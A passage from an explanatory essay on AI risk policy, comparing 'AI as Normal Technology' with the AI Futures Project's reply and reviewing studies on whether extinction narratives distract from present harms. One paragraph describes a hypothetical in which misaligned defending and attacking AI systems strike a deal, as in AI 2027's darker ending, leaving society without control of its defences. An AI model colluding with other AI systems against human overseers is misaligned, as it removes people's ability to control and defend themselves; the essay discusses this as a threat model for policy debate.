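- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets
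- building up knowledge and capacity, for instance through research on AI risks, transparency rules and more technical experts in government
- direct precautions such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers
- measures that help if AI is normal but might make a superintelligence harder to control, such as open models and competition among regulators

They would pursue the fourth group too, though cautiously and with a readiness to change course.

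"AI as Normal Technology" argues that drastic measures do harm if AI is a normal technology. If only a few companies may build powerful models, thousands of products will depend on the same ones, and an attacker who finds a flaw in one model can exploit it in every product that uses it. Computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s for the same reason. Outside researchers also lose the access they need to study safety. And if somebody steals a model or finds a cheaper way to train one, a society that relied on restrictions has no other defence.

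In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call a government measure "extraordinary" if it restricts people before there is clear evidence of harm, burdens companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Controlling nuclear weapons took a treaty, an inspection agency and decades of diplomacy, and it was possible because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, and openly available models are only months behind the best, so Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions can gain a few months at most.

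Their favourite precedent is computer security. For years, programs have been far better than unaided people at finding software flaws, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more than attackers, partly because they had better access to their own systems. The equivalent defence against biological attacks would be to screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI. They admit that the early internet was painful, with 15-year-olds bringing down major websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are still badly defended.

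They also explain why governments do so little to build resilience. It requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, which the US government is not very good at. A restriction on AI companies may need only a decision by the executive branch. So resilience may be the better policy but the less likely one, and a planner who counts on it is predicting that the government will be competent enough to achieve it.

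Another difficulty is that a "no regret" policy still has an opportunity cost. A policy that does 1 unit of good in every possible world never does harm, but the same money might have done 10 units in the world we turn out to live in. Decision theorists would call that a regret of 9. Knowing that a policy is safe to adopt is therefore not enough to decide how much of the budget it should get.

### The reply from the AI Futures Project

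The AI Futures Project agrees with much of this list, including transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and international cooperation. It calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies". The two sides disagree about what to do when measures conflict.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They contrast this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes from events that haven't happened yet. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or lower and another quarter at 40% or higher, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed by a factor of ten on the yearly risk of dying in one. The AI Futures Project argues that if we can plan for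 nuclear war despite this disagreement, we can also plan for misalignment.

The AI Futures Project's main example is the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. One extrapolated the growth in cases and expected a global disaster, while the other noted that very bad scenarios rarely happen and that this one required unproven assumptions. The first camp was right, and waiting for proof did harm. The project admits that some scares come to nothing, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, so one case proves little about how often alarms are justified. But it does show that being very uncertain about a danger is no reason to ignore it.

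The reply also describes a world where resilience fails. Defence against a hostile AI usually relies on other AI, and if the defending AI is misaligned too, the two may make a deal, as the American and Chinese systems do in the darker ending of AI 2027. Screening DNA orders would still help for a while, but no society would stay resilient after losing control of its own defences.

It also disputes the idea that spreading AI widely makes governments better able to respond. A government that suddenly needs to tighten sanctions on terrorists can do so more easily with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. This is a fair point about speed, though Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a few large banks can bring down a whole economy.

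Some claim that restrictions would delay AI by only a few months, but how much that delay matters depends on the threat model. If AI is a normal technology, a few months hardly matter, whereas in AI 2027, a delay of that length separates the ending where people align the AI from the one where it kills them.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

If money and attention are limited, planning for extinction may divert both from people whom AI is already harming. This criticism became prominent in 2023, when Nature's editors told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to that editorial, notes that the question had by then reached the White House and Downing Street.

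Loi and colleagues develop this argument further. They accept that long-term risks deserve attention, but they think multiplying probabilities by stakes is biased because it leaves out dignity and justice, which are harder to quantify than extinction. And once the stakes include all future generations, even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs anything that affects only people alive now. They also argue that the method leaves out slower routes to disaster, in which human rights abuses weaken democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against any large threat.

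The portfolio calculation helps show when the complaint about stakes is justified. With the original figures, the rare world got 20% of the budget and the likely world got more. If we multiply the loss in the rare world by a million to include future people, its share rises above 99.99%. So extinction overrides everything else in an expected-value calculation when the stakes are astronomical, but not always. A funder can avoid this by counting only people now alive or by setting fixed budgets for different causes.

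Experiments can test whether attention to extinction makes people care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 British. Each group read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms or its benefits, except a control group, which saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone. All participants then rated the risks and benefits of AI.

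The headlines about existential threats did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their effects on views of immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, were less clear:

| Question about immediate harms | Scale | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could AI cause them? | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
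| How likely are they within ten years? | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| How significant would they be? | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

If reading about extinction distracted people, these numbers should be negative. Only the −0.42 is, and it didn't recur in the third and largest study. The researchers tested dozens of hypotheses, so some results would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the −0.42 narrowly missed the usual threshold (adjusted p = 0.051), and the only clear effect in the table was the +0.18, which is in the opposite direction from distraction. In every group of the third study, participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

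This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public forget about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, and it doesn't directly measure effects on money or lawmakers' time, the main concerns of Loi and colleagues. For those, they cite the $336 million and examples of influence, such as a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy who in 2022 joined the office of Martin Heinrich, later one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. These facts show that people worried about extinction have money and access, but not that anyone else has lost either.

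To show that Open Philanthropy's $336 million came at the expense of work on present AI harms, we would need to know how the money would otherwise have been spent. That work lost nothing if the money would have gone to a cause other than AI, but a great deal if it would have funded research on discrimination by algorithms. Crowding out is more likely with lawmakers' time, because a committee with a week for AI has to choose its witnesses.

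The two sides disagree about which has more resources. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize AI safety research for focusing on harmful capabilities and neglecting the questions that matter if AI is a normal technology. The AI Futures Project answers that papers on concerns such as bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. Both can be right, since most researchers who study fairness don't call their work AI safety. The paper count also doesn't refute AlgorithmWatch, because it doesn't measure money or political influence.

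People who fear extinction may still have a reason to talk about nearer harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't relate the danger to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found more concern when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health. A campaigner could therefore talk about a likely harm while working on a rare one. That may win more support for regulation, but voters promised protection for their jobs may not accept a law aimed at superintelligence that does nothing for their jobs.
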